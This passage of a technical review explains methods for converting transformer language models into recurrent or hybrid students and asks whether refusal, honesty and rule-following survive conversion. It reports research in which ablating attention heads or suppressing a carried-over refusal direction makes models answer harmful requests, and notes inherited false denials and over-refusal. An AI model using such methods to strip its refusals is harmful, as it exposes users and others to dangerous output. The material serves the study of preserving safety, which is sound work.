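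Where possible, the developer should correct a fault in the teacher before generating the answers. Tang and Yen's results suggest that this can work, because students of the cautious Qwen3-32B avoided harm more often than students of the unmodified model. The cautious model's students were also less willing to take practical action when only property was at risk, so the developer should profile the teacher again after changing it.

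Correcting the fault after distillation is less reliable. When Tang and Yen gave the Qwen2.5-7B students general preference training for safety, harm avoidance reached 52% in the student of the unmodified teacher but only 39% in the student of the harm-accepting one. A harm-accepting teacher also made students less careful in on-policy distillation, where it only scored the students' own writing and there were no teacher-written answers to replace.

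If the developer can't correct the teacher, it can have another model answer the prompts closest to the fault. These should be new answers rather than edits of the old ones. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase their teachers' answers, and the difference between the students remained. Rosser and Lee removed all the bold formatting from their training data, and their model used bold just as often.

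The developer can also add prompts where the existing data has too few. Conmy added 660 questions about China to the censorship experiment. When Gemma 3 supplied honest answers, the student's rate of false denials fell from more than 30% to about 5%, while with Qwen's answers it rose to 48%. Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, since each one deals with a fault someone has already noticed. The replacement teacher needs profiling too, because Gemma 3 is also the model that passed on its negative emotion.

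## Converting a transformer into a recurrent or hybrid model

After vetting the teacher, a developer can build the student by taking most of its weights from the teacher, then training it to repair the damage that the new layers cause. Most recent conversion methods follow the same steps. HALO, which Chen and colleagues used to convert Qwen3 transformers, is a good example because it is simple and needs little training.

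### The steps in order

The developer first copies the parts of the model that stay the same in the new architecture. These include the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. A recurrent layer also uses queries, keys and values, so the attention layer's query, key, value and output weights can be copied directly into it.

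The recurrent layer also has parts that attention lacks, such as the matrix F that controls forgetting and often a gate that scales the output. The teacher has no weights for these, so they start at default or random values. HALO avoids this problem for F by using Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer that forgets at fixed rates. But it adds output gates that start with random weights, and it gives each head its own keys and values where the teacher's heads shared them. These additions make the student about 10% larger than the teacher.

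Next, each new layer learns to stand in for the attention layer it may replace. The loss for layer l is the mean squared error between their outputs:

L₁ = mean of [Rₗ(x) − Aₗ(x)]²

Here A is the teacher's attention layer, x is its input, and R is the recurrent layer. Only the new layers are trained. Because x always comes from the teacher, the new layers don't depend on one another and can be trained in parallel. Chen and colleagues used 320 million tokens for this step. With 1.3 billion, the finished model was worse at finding a sentence hidden in a very long text.

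The developer then decides which attention layers to keep and assembles the hybrid. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so layers that work well separately can still make a poor model together. To correct this, the whole student trains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities:

L₂ = Σₜ D(P(· | x₁…xₜ) ‖ Q(· | x₁…xₜ))

P is the teacher and Q is the student, so this is the forward KL divergence. HALO minimizes it over a billion tokens. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Raising the peak rate to ten times the best value lowered the student's average score on commonsense benchmarks from 56.4 to 36.8.

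The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on longer passages:

L₃ = −Σₜ log Q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ)

This trains the student to predict the actual next token in the text, without using the teacher. HALO uses another billion tokens here, in passages of 16,000 tokens instead of 512. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three training stages took 91 GPU-hours in total.

HALO also changes the attention layers it keeps, so a hybrid that uses attention in a quarter of its layers doesn't preserve a quarter of the teacher's attention intact. Before the KL stage, HALO removes these layers' position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text, and adds an output gate. It then trains their weights along with the rest of the model.

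### Choosing which attention layers to keep

Recall suffers badly if no attention layer remains, so Chen and colleagues looked for the layers on which recall depends most. They put one recurrent layer at a time into the original model and tested the result. The importance of layer i is

sᵢ = (max R − Rᵢ) / (max C − Cᵢ + ε)

where Rᵢ is the model's average on three recall tests with layer i replaced, and Cᵢ is its average on three commonsense tests. Each maximum is the best result for any single replacement, and ε is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A high score means that replacing the layer costs a lot of recall but little common sense. HALO keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the layers.

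Here is the calculation for an imaginary four-layer model in which HALO would keep one layer as attention. The scores omit ε where it makes no difference.

| Layer replaced | Recall (R) | Common sense (C) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 / 0.000001 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 |

HALO would keep layer 2. Replacing layer 3 lowers recall slightly more than replacing layer 2 does, but it also lowers common-sense performance much more, so layer 3 gets a lower score.

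The formula can also give high importance to a layer that could be replaced with almost no harm. Suppose layer 1's recall were 0.65 instead of 0.70. The best recall would then be layer 4's 0.66, layer 1's importance would jump to 0.01 / 0.000001, or 10,000, and HALO would keep layer 1. The layer with the best commonsense result always has a denominator of one millionth, so it nearly always ranks first unless it also has the best recall.

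Other methods choose very different layers. HALO keeps seven of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, but KL-LS, which ranks layers by the student's KL divergence from the teacher, selects only two of those seven.

It isn't clear which choice of attention layers is best. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, a model with HALO's choice found 94.1% of the sentences hidden in 32,000-token texts, while one with evenly spaced attention layers found 68.2%. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods using two sizes of Qwen3 and three types of recurrent layer, with the same training afterwards. On a long-context benchmark, HALO's choice did worse than even spacing in three of the six settings.

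Lan and colleagues' own method, FlashMorph2, did best in all six. It repeatedly draws a random set of attention layers, runs the resulting hybrid, and adjusts both the weights and the odds of drawing each layer to reduce the KL divergence from the teacher. It then discards those weights and starts the real distillation with the layers it has chosen.

Testing whole hybrids matters because one layer can offset or compound another's errors. Lan and colleagues also tried a variant that scored each layer on inputs from the teacher instead of the hybrid. This variant put all seven attention layers among the network's last eight layers, and the resulting model scored 44.9 on the long-context benchmark, compared with 74.5 for the full method.

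None of these methods measures whether replacing a layer changes how often the model refuses harmful requests or admits uncertainty. A developer could use such a measure in HALO's formula in place of recall, or require a minimum score on it before replacing a layer.

### The first methods, in 2024

The practice of aligning the layers before distilling the whole model owes much to MOHAWK, a method that Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, used to convert a transformer into a Mamba model. MOHAWK has an extra step at the start. For a text of T tokens, one can describe either an attention layer or a Mamba layer as a T-by-T grid of numbers, in which the entry in row i and column j says how much token i takes from token j. MOHAWK first trains the student's grid to match the teacher's by minimizing

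‖M_T(x) − M_S(x)‖_F

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. It then matches the layers' outputs, copies the remaining weights and distills the whole model. The three stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens.

A recurrent layer doesn't normally build this grid. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) explains that training has to construct it specially and that its size grows with the square of the text's length. HALO skips this step and goes straight to matching outputs.

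Bick and colleagues distilled Phi-1.5, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, using text from C4, a collection of web pages. A hybrid that kept four of the 24 attention layers averaged 66.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for Phi-1.5. Distilling without the two alignment stages gave much worse results. Since Phi-1.5 had no post-training, the experiment is evidence only about capability.

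Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, converted chat models instead. Their main teachers were Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each wrote answers to prompts from two chat datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The hybrid student then trained on those answers with a mixed loss:

L = Σₜ [−log Q(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) + 0.1 · D(P ‖ Q)]

where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and the divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. The student therefore learned from both hard and soft labels.

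The researchers froze the MLP layers during this stage because they assumed that these layers hold most of the model's knowledge. They tested the student using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. With half the attention layers kept, the student's perplexity was 2.09. It was 9.1 when the MLP layers were also trained, and 7.4 when the Mamba layers started from random weights instead of the teacher's attention weights.

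Distillation was only the first of three stages. Wang and colleagues next ran SFT on public instruction datasets and then DPO on preference pairs. Ordinarily, DPO measures how far the model has moved from the model it started as. They measured the distance from the teacher:

L = −log σ(β log [Q(y⁺|x) / P(y⁺|x)] − β log [Q(y⁻|x) / P(y⁻|x)])

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The teacher P replaces π₀ in the earlier formula for DPO's end point. In theory, training therefore moves the student toward the teacher's behavior as adjusted by the preference pairs, even if distillation failed to transfer some of that behavior.

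The two later stages, SFT and DPO, produced a large gain only when combined. One distilled hybrid scored 5.55 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10 by GPT-4. Adding SFT alone raised the score to 5.61 and adding DPO alone lowered it to 5.42, but adding both raised it to 6.69.

This extra training did more than restore the teacher's behavior. The hybrid of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that kept half its attention layers scored 7.35 on MT-Bench, below the original's 8.00, but won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, 29.6% against 22.9%. In a later experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B supplied the starting weights. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, one of the hybrids scored 40.3 before DPO and 50.2 after it, while the original 8B model scored 42.7. For a developer who wants to preserve the old model's dispositions, this welcome gain is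 also a sign that DPO moved the student away from that model.

### Why direct distillation into Mamba fails

Distilling a transformer directly into a Mamba model would avoid the complexity of the alignment stages. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Apple tried this in *Attention to Mamba* with Pythia-1B, a base model. The student's perplexity stayed above 100, while the teacher's was 13.86.

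*Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why matching outputs alone works poorly. The training signal weakens as it passes back from the output to the early layers, and the student gets no direct information about which earlier tokens the teacher attended to. The paper's method suits a student that isn't built from the teacher's weights. Small networks translate between the vectors that Mamba uses to write to and read from its state and the teacher's keys and queries, and the loss is the squared distance between them. If the two models have different numbers of layers, each student layer learns from the teacher layer at about the same relative depth.

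Moudgil and colleagues took a different route, with linear attention as a halfway point. Attention weights each earlier token by exp(q·k), which requires every earlier key. A recurrent layer has only its state. The two could agree if some function φ split the exponential into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key, so that exp(q·k) = φ(q)·φ(k). Then

Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ = φ(q) Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀvᵢ

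and the layer could store the sum on the right as its state, adding one term for each new token.

Such a function exists, but its output is infinitely long. When q and k are single numbers instead of vectors, exp(qk) expands to 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 + …, which has infinitely many terms, each of which splits into a power of q times a power of k. Stopping after three terms gives 2.5 when qk is 1, close to the true value of 2.72. When qk is 9, it gives 50.5, but the true value is 8,103. A shortened φ therefore approximates weak matches well but greatly underestimates the very strong ones that let attention pick out a single word.

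Moudgil and colleagues trained a small network in each layer to act as φ, rather than shortening the series. This technique is known as Hedgehog. They froze everything except φ and used a loss based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the student's and teacher's layer outputs. This stage used a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

They then turned each linear attention layer into a Mamba layer that initially computed the same result. They used the learned φ(k) to write to Mamba's state and φ(q) to read from it, started the decay at 1 so that the state didn't fade, and initialized the extra gate and convolution to pass their inputs through unchanged. After another nine billion tokens of training, with only the embeddings frozen, the student's perplexity was 14.01.

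The student's perplexity is very close to the teacher's 13.86, but this doesn't mean the two models behave almost identically. The nine-billion-token stage trained the student to predict the actual next token of OpenWebText, not the teacher's probabilities. The perplexity test used held-out text from the same collection, so part of the match may come from training on similar text. The student scored below its teacher on seven of ten other benchmarks.

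Most of the improvement over direct distillation seems to come from putting the teacher's weights into a layer that closely resembles attention, rather than from the first stage. When Moudgil and colleagues skipped the first stage and used all ten billion tokens on the second, perplexity still fell to 15.74.

### Setting the new parts from the teacher's attention

A student that inherits the teacher's attention weights can still perform very badly before further training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, converted part of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to Gated DeltaNet layers by copying those weights and leaving the new parts at their default values. The converted model had a perplexity of 37,337 before any further training. The defaults for forgetting, writing and output did not reflect how the teacher used its attention, so the layers could erase useful information or add noise.

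Taylor-Calibrate sets these parts by measuring the teacher's attention on a small sample of text. For each head, it calculates d, the average distance that the head looks back. It then chooses a decay rate g so that half of a stored item remains after d tokens:

exp(g)ᵈ = 1/2, so g = −ln 2 / d

A head that attends 10 tokens back on average gets a memory that keeps 93.3% of its content at each step, and a head that attends 1,000 tokens back gets one that keeps 99.93%.

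Taylor-Calibrate initially makes tokens write more strongly to the state in heads with more concentrated attention. The write strength starts at 0.3 + 0.4c, where c runs from 0 for the head with the most spread-out attention in its layer to 1 for the head with the most concentrated. Taylor-Calibrate also rescales the values to match the size of the teacher's output and starts the output gate close to zero so that an untrained layer has little effect on the rest of the network. It then runs a short layer-by-layer alignment with a squared-error loss like HALO's.

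On the same model, the measurements alone reduced the starting perplexity to 22,471, the alignment alone reduced it to 2,016, and the two together reduced it to 424. Alignment contributes more, but it works much better from a sensible starting point.

In several representative runs, the calibrated students needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer distillation tokens to reach a given quality, but this advantage shrank during training. After 700 million tokens, a Qwen3-8B student with evenly spaced attention layers averaged 70.0 on short benchmarks with calibration and 69.4 without it, compared with 70.7 for the teacher. Taylor-Calibrate therefore mostly reduces the number of tokens needed for conversion. All four teachers were post-trained models, but the evaluation covered only capabilities.

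### What the training budgets buy

Published token budgets for conversion range from 40 million to about a trillion, partly because they cover different work. Chen and colleagues list 400 billion tokens for Jet-Nemotron, a method that searches for a good architecture during conversion, and 25 billion for KL-LS. KL-LS uses nearly all of its tokens to choose layers, because it repeats a distillation run for each one. They estimate that it needs 700 million tokens per layer plus 600 million, or 25.8 billion for a 36-layer model.

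*When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang et al., 2026) gives figures for several other methods. LoLCATs used 40 million tokens but left a gap in knowledge, RADLADS used 700 million to produce purely recurrent models, and Llamba used about 8 billion. The trillion-token figure is for MiniCPM-SALA, whose training included further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

GenDistill used about 800 million tokens to convert Qwen3-0.6B, a post-trained transformer, into a hybrid with seven attention layers. It first trained only the query and key weights, for 30 million tokens. These weights started from random values because copying them from the teacher had not reliably helped. It then trained all the weights in the new layers for another 30 million tokens. Both steps minimized the squared distance between the student's and teacher's layer outputs on educational web text in English and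 Chinese.

Kostelec and colleagues then ran two rounds of whole-model distillation, both with forward KL. The first used 500 million tokens of the same web text. The second used 250 million tokens of instruction data, with answers written by Qwen3 models and checked for correctness, and computed the loss only on those answers. They kept the seven attention layers frozen throughout. In a separate comparison, freezing these layers during the instruction round raised the average score on six benchmarks by 5.2 points when the model had to write out its answers.

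The kind of text matters as much as the amount if the goal is to preserve dispositions. These are the main methods with their teachers:

| Method | Teacher | Training text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK, Bick and colleagues | Phi-1.5 (base) | Web pages | 3 billion, or 5 billion for the hybrid |
| Mamba in the Llama, Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (chat) | The teacher's answers to chat prompts, then instruction data and preference pairs | 20 billion |
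| HALO, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B (post-trained) | Educational web pages | 2.3 billion |
| Attention to Mamba, Moudgil and colleagues | Pythia-1B (base) | Web pages | 10 billion |
| Taylor-Calibrate, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models, 1.5B to 8B (post-trained) | SFTMix v0.2 in the longest run | 700 million in the main runs |
| GenDistill, Kostelec and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B (post-trained) | Web pages, then answers written by Qwen3 models | 800 million |

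HALO's teachers have post-trained dispositions, but its training text rarely elicits them. On an educational web page, the teacher mostly predicts how the page continues. A refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so a student could lose the habit of refusing with almost no increase in its loss. Any refusals that survive must come largely from the copied weights or from how training on web pages happens to generalize. The same is true of Lan and colleagues' hybrids, which were also trained on web text.

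Mamba in the Llama and GenDistill train the student on answers to instructions, so the teacher's dispositions can affect the loss directly, but only where a prompt calls for them. GenDistill selects answers for correctness, which is easiest to check in subjects such as mathematics and code, and answers in those subjects give the student little practice in declining dangerous requests.

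## Where refusal sits in the network and whether conversion keeps it

A conversion copies the teacher's MLP layers and replaces most of its attention layers. The student may therefore inherit a disposition that the MLP layers produce, but it has to relearn one that attention produces, often from text that rarely calls for it. Researchers have studied the internal mechanisms of refusing harmful requests more closely than those of any other disposition, and nearly all of that work is on transformers.

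### Transplanting weights from a model that refuses

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights between models to find out which weights are responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. The researchers copied either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights from the safety-trained model into the other one. They then tested the result only on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model had answered before the copying, so copying nothing would give 0 refusals out of 30 and copying every weight would give 30.

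| Model pair and benchmark | Refusals with attention weights copied | Refusals with MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen-based, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen-based, AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every row. In a larger test on the Qwen-based pair, they restored 61 out of 100, compared with 8 for attention. They also transferred more of the safety-trained model's excess caution. Of 100 harmless requests picked to reveal over-refusal, the model with copied MLP weights refused 33, and the one with copied attention weights refused 2.

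This is encouraging for conversion, but part of the gap may come from the size of the MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they have about four times as many weights as the attention layers, so copying them changes more of the model. Copying the MLP weights also wasn't always enough. On SGXSTest, the Llama model refused only 4 of the 30 requests with the MLP weights and none with the attention weights. Most of those refusals seem to need the safety-trained versions of both sets of weights.

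Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all of them. Since the layers interact, a developer can't predict how much refusal a converted model will keep by adding up the separate effects of the copied parts.

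### Recognizing harm and writing the refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In four transformer chat models, they found that switching off the small share of attention heads that contributed most to refusal made the models answer many more harmful requests. In Llama 2, some heads ranked near the top for every prompt, and most of the important ones were in the middle to upper layers.

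Both results can be true because switching off a part tests whether refusal depends on it, while copying a part tests whether it can produce refusal in a model that otherwise wouldn't refuse. A model might need attention to detect that a request is harmful, even if safety training mostly changed what the MLP layers do next.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found roughly this division of labor in 18 pairs of transformers, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Every attention or MLP layer in a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. To measure recognition of harm, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single layer's output. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each point into scores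 for the next token and calculated

E = log Σᵣ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Here z is a token's score, the first sum covers tokens that suggest a refusal, and the second covers tokens that suggest compliance. A layer's contribution is E just after the layer minus E just before it. A contribution of 2 multiplies the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token by about seven. The researchers then subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a layer that pushes toward refusal equally on both scores zero.

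Harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. MLP layers contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 post-trained models, and post-training had strengthened their contribution in each one. Post-training had not systematically made harmfulness easier to read, because the base models already represented it clearly. Altering early attention outputs changed how strongly the model leaned toward refusing, and restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers undid much of that change.

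The two studies of MLP layers have conflicting results about depth. Weng and colleagues found the strongest contributions near the end of the network, well after layers 8 to 11. Their score may favor late layers because it measures only a layer's immediate effect on the next-token scores, which leaves out any effect a middle layer has through later ones.

There is also evidence that safety behavior has no separate location in the network. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports finding no set of directions, in either the weights or the internal activity of aligned models, that captures only safety behavior. A developer therefore probably can't protect refusal during conversion by finding a few "safety weights" and freezing them.

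### What conversion could break

These results suggest that conversion may keep the components that write refusals but damage the signal that triggers them. This inference comes from experiments on transformers and still needs to be tested on converted models.

HALO trains on educational web pages, so a new layer could lose the part of the attention output that marks a request as harmful and still have a very low loss. But if the new layers reproduce the attention outputs closely enough in general, they may keep that signal even though nothing in the training text singled it out.

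A transformer can similarly lose the trigger when the form of its input changes. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) trained Llama3-8B to do tasks on text rewritten in another form. The model's safety behavior remained strong on ordinary text but failed 40.3% of the time on the rewritten text. Adding refusal examples in ordinary text lowered the failure rate only to 38.3%, while adding them in the rewritten form restored much of the refusal behavior. If conversion causes the same kind of failure, the refusals the teacher learned earlier may not be enough, and the student will need examples of harmful requests and refusals while its new layers are training.

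The parts of the network that produce refusals could change too, because copying the MLP weights only sets their starting values. Wang and colleagues froze these weights during distillation but trained them during the SFT and DPO stages. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, froze them while aligning the new layers, then trained the whole student. In that second stage, their loss put a weight of 0.9 on predicting the actual next token and only 0.1 on matching the teacher's probabilities. Training only to match the teacher had produced a worse student, which they attribute to holding it too close to the teacher. Their weighting may be better for capability, but a developer who wants to preserve dispositions has more reason to keep the student close to the teacher.

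Hauzenberger and colleagues call a distillation lossless if the student matches or beats its teacher across a set of benchmarks, within a chosen tolerance. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code, science and chat, so a student could count as lossless even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### The same representation in recurrent models

A more basic worry is that recurrent layers can't represent refusal in the way a transformer does. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, offer good evidence that they can. They compared transformers with Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model; RWKV-6, another kind of recurrent model; and Zamba2, a hybrid. They gave the same prompts to two models at a time and looked for the rotation R that best lined up their internal activity:

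minimize ‖R Xₛ − Xₜ‖_F, subject to RᵀR = I

Xₛ and Xₜ contain the activations of the source and target models. The constraint lets R rotate the source's activation space but not stretch or bend it. A rotation can't create a signal for harm that the source model never had, whereas a more flexible mapping might.

A probe for harmful requests was then trained on the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and rotated into the other models. Scores are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rotated probe scored 1.00 in all three models. Control versions, which used mismatched or shuffled data, scored between 0.33 and 0.52.

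Perfect scores can mean a test is too easy, so Bosco and Srinivasan also held out the hardest category of prompts. The rotated probe's score in Falcon-Mamba fell to 0.75, and the score of a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself fell to 0.78. On harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure and wording, a probe of Falcon-Mamba's layer outputs scored 0.99, while a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words.

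There is also evidence that the shared representation affects behavior. Suppressing the refusal direction carried over from Llama raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while suppressing a random direction gave a rate of 9.0%. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because suppressing a random direction had more than half the effect of suppressing the real one. In Zamba2, the effect was very strong at the Mamba layers but small and inconclusive at the attention layers. The few attention layers kept in a hybrid may therefore not preserve its refusals, although Zamba2's attention layers are unusual in reusing the same weights at several depths.

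These models were all trained separately, so their similarity shows that recurrent models can learn much the same representation of refusal as a transformer without inheriting it from one. A converted student might keep its teacher's representation, or might lose it and need similar training to get it back.

### Evidence from converted models

Chen and colleagues caution that all existing methods for distilling into hybrids may weaken alignment, and that instruction following may suffer too. They attribute the risk in HALO to its use of pretraining-style text and leave open how to recover the lost behavior efficiently. They evaluated only commonsense reasoning and recall, so they did not measure the loss.

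Switching to chat data may not solve the problem. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares students distilled with and without a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's. In all three model families, distilling with the template moved the student further from its original refusal direction and left harmful and harmless prompts less separated along that direction. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safety. Neither result comes from a conversion, but they suggest that the content of chat data matters more than its chat format.

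No published study appears to have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after conversion. The closest result on a disposition comes from *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converted a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 transformer to recurrent layers. The paper reports that persona alignment, meaning the character the model had learned to present, can survive conversion "essentially for free".

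On multiple-choice questions, the same student chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 of 161 questions it gave the same letter however the researchers ordered the options. They concluded that forgetting alone couldn't explain this pattern, and that the student had lost the link between its knowledge and the answer labels. Refusal could fail in the same way, with the student still representing a request as harmful but no longer refusing it.

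There is almost as little evidence on honesty. Wang and colleagues tested their hybrids on TruthfulQA, but only by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. Before DPO, both hybrids built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly below the original. Two smaller hybrids scored 42.0 and 34.8, against 38.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model they were built from. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the hybrids also learned from a much larger teacher and new data.

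The same researchers converted Llama-3-8B-Instruct several times, keeping a different share of its attention layers each time. These are the scores of the versions with Mamba-2 layers, after SFT and DPO:

| Attention layers kept | TruthfulQA | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| 25% | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| 12.5% | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| None | 40.2 | 45.2 |

Scores fell further on TruthfulQA than on MMLU as attention was removed. A model can choose a false answer because it doesn't know the true one, so the larger drop doesn't show a loss of honesty.

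Refusal could be tested directly without training a new model, since Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have both released converted models. A converted student keeps much of its teacher's network, so a probe trained on the teacher might work on the student with little or no rotation. If the student answered harmful requests that the probe still detected, the fault would likely be in how the student produces refusals. If both this probe and one trained on the student failed, the new layers would probably have lost the signal of harm.

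## Weak recall and copying, and the effect on following instructions

A model mostly needs to understand the current message to refuse a dangerous request, but to obey a rule from the start of a long conversation, it also has to recall the rule. Recurrent layers are weakest at recall, so a converted student could keep its teacher's habit of following rules and still break one because it can't recall its wording.

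### Why a fixed-size state limits copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the basic limit by counting. Suppose a model reads a string and then has to write it out again. If its only record of the string is a state of fixed size, its output depends on that state alone. Two strings that leave the model in the same state produce the same output, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. It can't copy more strings than it has states:

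share of strings copied correctly ≤ |S| / Dᴸ

Here |S| is the number of possible states, D is the number of letters in the alphabet and L is the length of the string. A 3-bit state has 8 possible values. There are 32 five-letter strings made of a's and b's, so the model can copy at most 8 of them, or 25%. Each extra letter in the string halves that maximum.

A transformer avoids this limit because its store of keys and values grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputting the token that came next. This can fail only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the string.

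Most recurrent states in use are far too large for the counting limit to matter at ordinary lengths. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 1.05 mebibytes in one of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers could hold more than half a million tokens. Using that space is the harder problem, because stored items interfere with each other long before the state is full, and the layer has to learn what to store during training.

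In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model to learn to copy 300-letter strings. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. Among pretrained models, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book in the prompt, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text.

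The length of the training texts also matters. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that recurrent models learn to forget only if those texts contain more information than the state can hold. Otherwise, a model can do well in training by keeping nearly everything, and its performance then degrades on longer texts. But in *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026), purely recurrent models declined only gently beyond their training length. They also did better than a transformer, although that transformer had not been adapted to longer texts, which developers would normally do.

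### The heads that do the retrieving

Only a few attention heads do most of a transformer's retrieval. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a two-step process they call gather-and-aggregate. In a multiple-choice question with each option on its own line, a gather head collects the content of each option into the newline token at the end of that line. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the word "Answer:" to those newline tokens and selects the one that holds the right option.

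They demonstrated this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B cut down to about 4 billion parameters, with one gather head and one aggregate head left in its last two layers. Its MMLU score fell from 66.3% to 24.4% without the gather head and to 25.6% without the aggregate head, both about what random guessing would give. The average on benchmarks that need knowledge but little retrieval stayed at 39%. In the full model, other heads can partly compensate. Its accuracy at looking up one of 20 stored pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

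State-space models learn the same two steps but perform them less precisely. Their gather heads mix in text from neighboring options, and their aggregate heads spread over tokens near the right one. Falcon-Mamba needed four aggregate channels to reach 86% of its MMLU score, while the cut-down Llama reached 98% of its score with one head.

The researchers also converted Llama-3.1-8B to Mamba-2 layers, training each layer separately and skipping the final whole-model distillation. The student scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. They then put the original attention layers back one at a time. Most had little effect or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Two heads in that layer accounted for the whole gain.

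A converted model's low MMLU score can therefore reflect poor retrieval as well as lost knowledge. Poor retrieval may also help explain why the student in the previous section kept choosing "A".

### Ranking answers and writing them

Some tests hardly measure retrieval. Kostelec and colleagues compared two ways of testing QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a recurrent model that other researchers had converted from the transformer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a ranking test, the evaluator supplies several answers, calculates the probability the model gives to each, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. In a writing test, the model generates an answer one token at a time, and a program extracts and checks it.

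The ranking scores below come from the original QRWKV6 paper, and Kostelec and colleagues ran the writing tests themselves. Each cell gives the teacher's score first and the student's second:

| Benchmark | Ranking | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 81.5 / 81.4 | 91.9 / 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 55.0 / 56.3 | 87.7 / 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.5 / 79.0 | 82.3 / 49.9 |
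| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 71.4 / 71.1 | 66.2 / 57.5 |
| **Average gap** | **0.2** | **20.8** |
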